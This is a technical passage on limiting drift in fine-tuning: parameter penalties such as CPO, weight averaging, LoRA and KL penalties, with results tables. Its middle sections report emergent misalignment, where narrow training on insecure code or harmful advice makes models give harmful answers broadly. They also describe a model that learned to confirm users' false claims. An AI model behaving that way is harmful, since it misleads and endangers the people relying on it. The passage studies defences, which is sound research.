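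### Limiting changes to the parameters

A penalty on parameter changes needs no additional text and affects every prompt at once. The simplest version adds the squared distance between the policy's weights and the reference model's to the loss. It treats all weights alike, although changing some of them hardly affects any output. Elastic weight consolidation instead multiplies each squared change by an estimate of that weight's Fisher information, which requires gradients on earlier data.

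Luo and colleagues replace that estimate with the distance each parameter moved during the previous task. They argue that important parameters tend to move further, although this also depends on the noise in the gradients and on how they align with the reward. Their method, CPO, protects the fraction of parameters in each weight matrix that moved most, and adds

(λ/n) Σ |θ_k − θ_k,old|

to the loss, where the sum runs over the n protected parameters. Its cost is mainly the memory for the previous weights and a record of which parameters to protect.

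They added CPO to GSPO, a variant of GRPO. These are the average accuracies of Qwen3-VL-4B on the five tasks, in per cent:

| Training | Immediately after each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Random parameters protected, absolute changes | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| Most-moved parameters protected, squared changes | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Both the choice of parameters and the form of the penalty mattered. The pull of a squared penalty weakens as a parameter approaches its old value, so many small changes can remain, while an absolute penalty pulls equally hard at any distance. CPO also kept the KL on earlier tasks lower than GSPO did, which is more direct evidence that it limited drift.

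This success is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues found that total weight change predicts forgetting poorly. Which parameters change may matter more than the total change. CPO also protects no parameters during the first task, so in preference training it would need an earlier stage, such as supervised fine-tuning, to supply the list of parameters to protect.

Weight averaging limits changes after training. The developer replaces the policy's parameters with

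θ_avg = θ_ref + a(θ − θ_ref)

for some a between 0 and 1. In the quadratic approximation above, this multiplies the KL by a² at every prefix, visited or not. With a at one half, the KL falls to a quarter, while a reward gain proportional to the parameter change falls only to half. Averaging costs almost nothing, but it reverses useful changes along with harmful ones, and the approximation fails for large changes. EMA-PG uses averaging for the opposite purpose, moving the reference model towards the policy.

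Low-rank updates (LoRA) keep the original weights fixed and add to them the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 update has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far. In a test by Marek and colleagues, a 205-million-parameter model learned less mathematics and forgot more of its pretraining with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

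### Unwanted generalisation from narrow fine-tuning

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to everyday questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to prevent this during supervised fine-tuning.

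They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers from one of four domains. One defence added a KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the fine-tuning data itself. Another mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, selecting answers that misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did and removing refusals. A language model judged how many responses were misaligned, in per cent:

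| Fine-tuning data | General questions: no defence | KL | Selected data | Same domain: no defence | KL | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by at least 90% in every domain, although it was never computed on those questions. The penalty's effect, like drift, can therefore spread to other prompts through shared parameters. Part of the reduction may reflect weaker learning, because the penalty also lowered misalignment within the training domain. Kaczér and colleagues count this lower in-domain misalignment as a disadvantage, since they use the narrow behaviour to test whether a model can still learn its task under a defence.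 Each figure comes from a single run.

All these models used rank-32 LoRA, so a low-rank update did not prevent the problem. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 updates in a few layers.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) computed the KL on other prompts instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the effect to medicine, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A reverse-KL penalty on these examples balanced learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere better than the more complex methods they tried, and better than mixing the examples into the training data. They suggest that mixing teaches the model the particular answers in the examples, which came from another source, whereas the KL penalty preserves the original model's behaviour.

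The choice of prompts limited this protection. In another experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which the assistant always agreed with the user. The model then became more likely to confirm users' false claims. Examples about capital cities did not prevent this on questions about greatest common divisors; only examples about that topic did. A set of auxiliary prompts may therefore leave large gaps in protection even when the KL on those prompts is close to zero.

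### When the penalty blocks wanted changes

Preference training depends on generalisation, because labellers can rank responses to only a small share of the prompts that users will send. A KL penalty on an auxiliary prompt resists improvements that generalise to that prompt as strongly as it resists harmful changes, because no reward there offsets the penalty.

Training can substantially improve a model's performance on prompts it never visits. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to navigate with compass directions. Its accuracy with directions it had not trained on, such as "left" and "right", rose from 80.8% to 91.8%. A strong penalty on prompts with those directions could have prevented the gain.

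Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty can block learning completely. In one task, they changed the meanings of arithmetic operators, so training had to override the usual meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but accuracy stayed at 0% or 1% with the penalty. The same penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data. Accuracy there was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In a small GRPO test on school mathematics, a penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. The objection is therefore strongest when training must reverse an existing behaviour, which preference training sometimes has to do.

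Developers can limit this drawback by choosing where to apply the penalty. Azarbal and colleagues observed that its protection was narrow, so a KL penalty on refusals of dangerous requests may leave the style of ordinary answers free to change. In RLHF, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, developers can also add new prompts to the training set without new human labels, because a reward model can score the responses. On those prompts, the reward can outweigh the penalty for good changes, while the penalty limits the rest. This requires generating more responses, and the reward model may score them inaccurately when the prompts are unfamiliar. Where its scores are unreliable and the reference model already behaves well, a KL penalty without a reward is safer.
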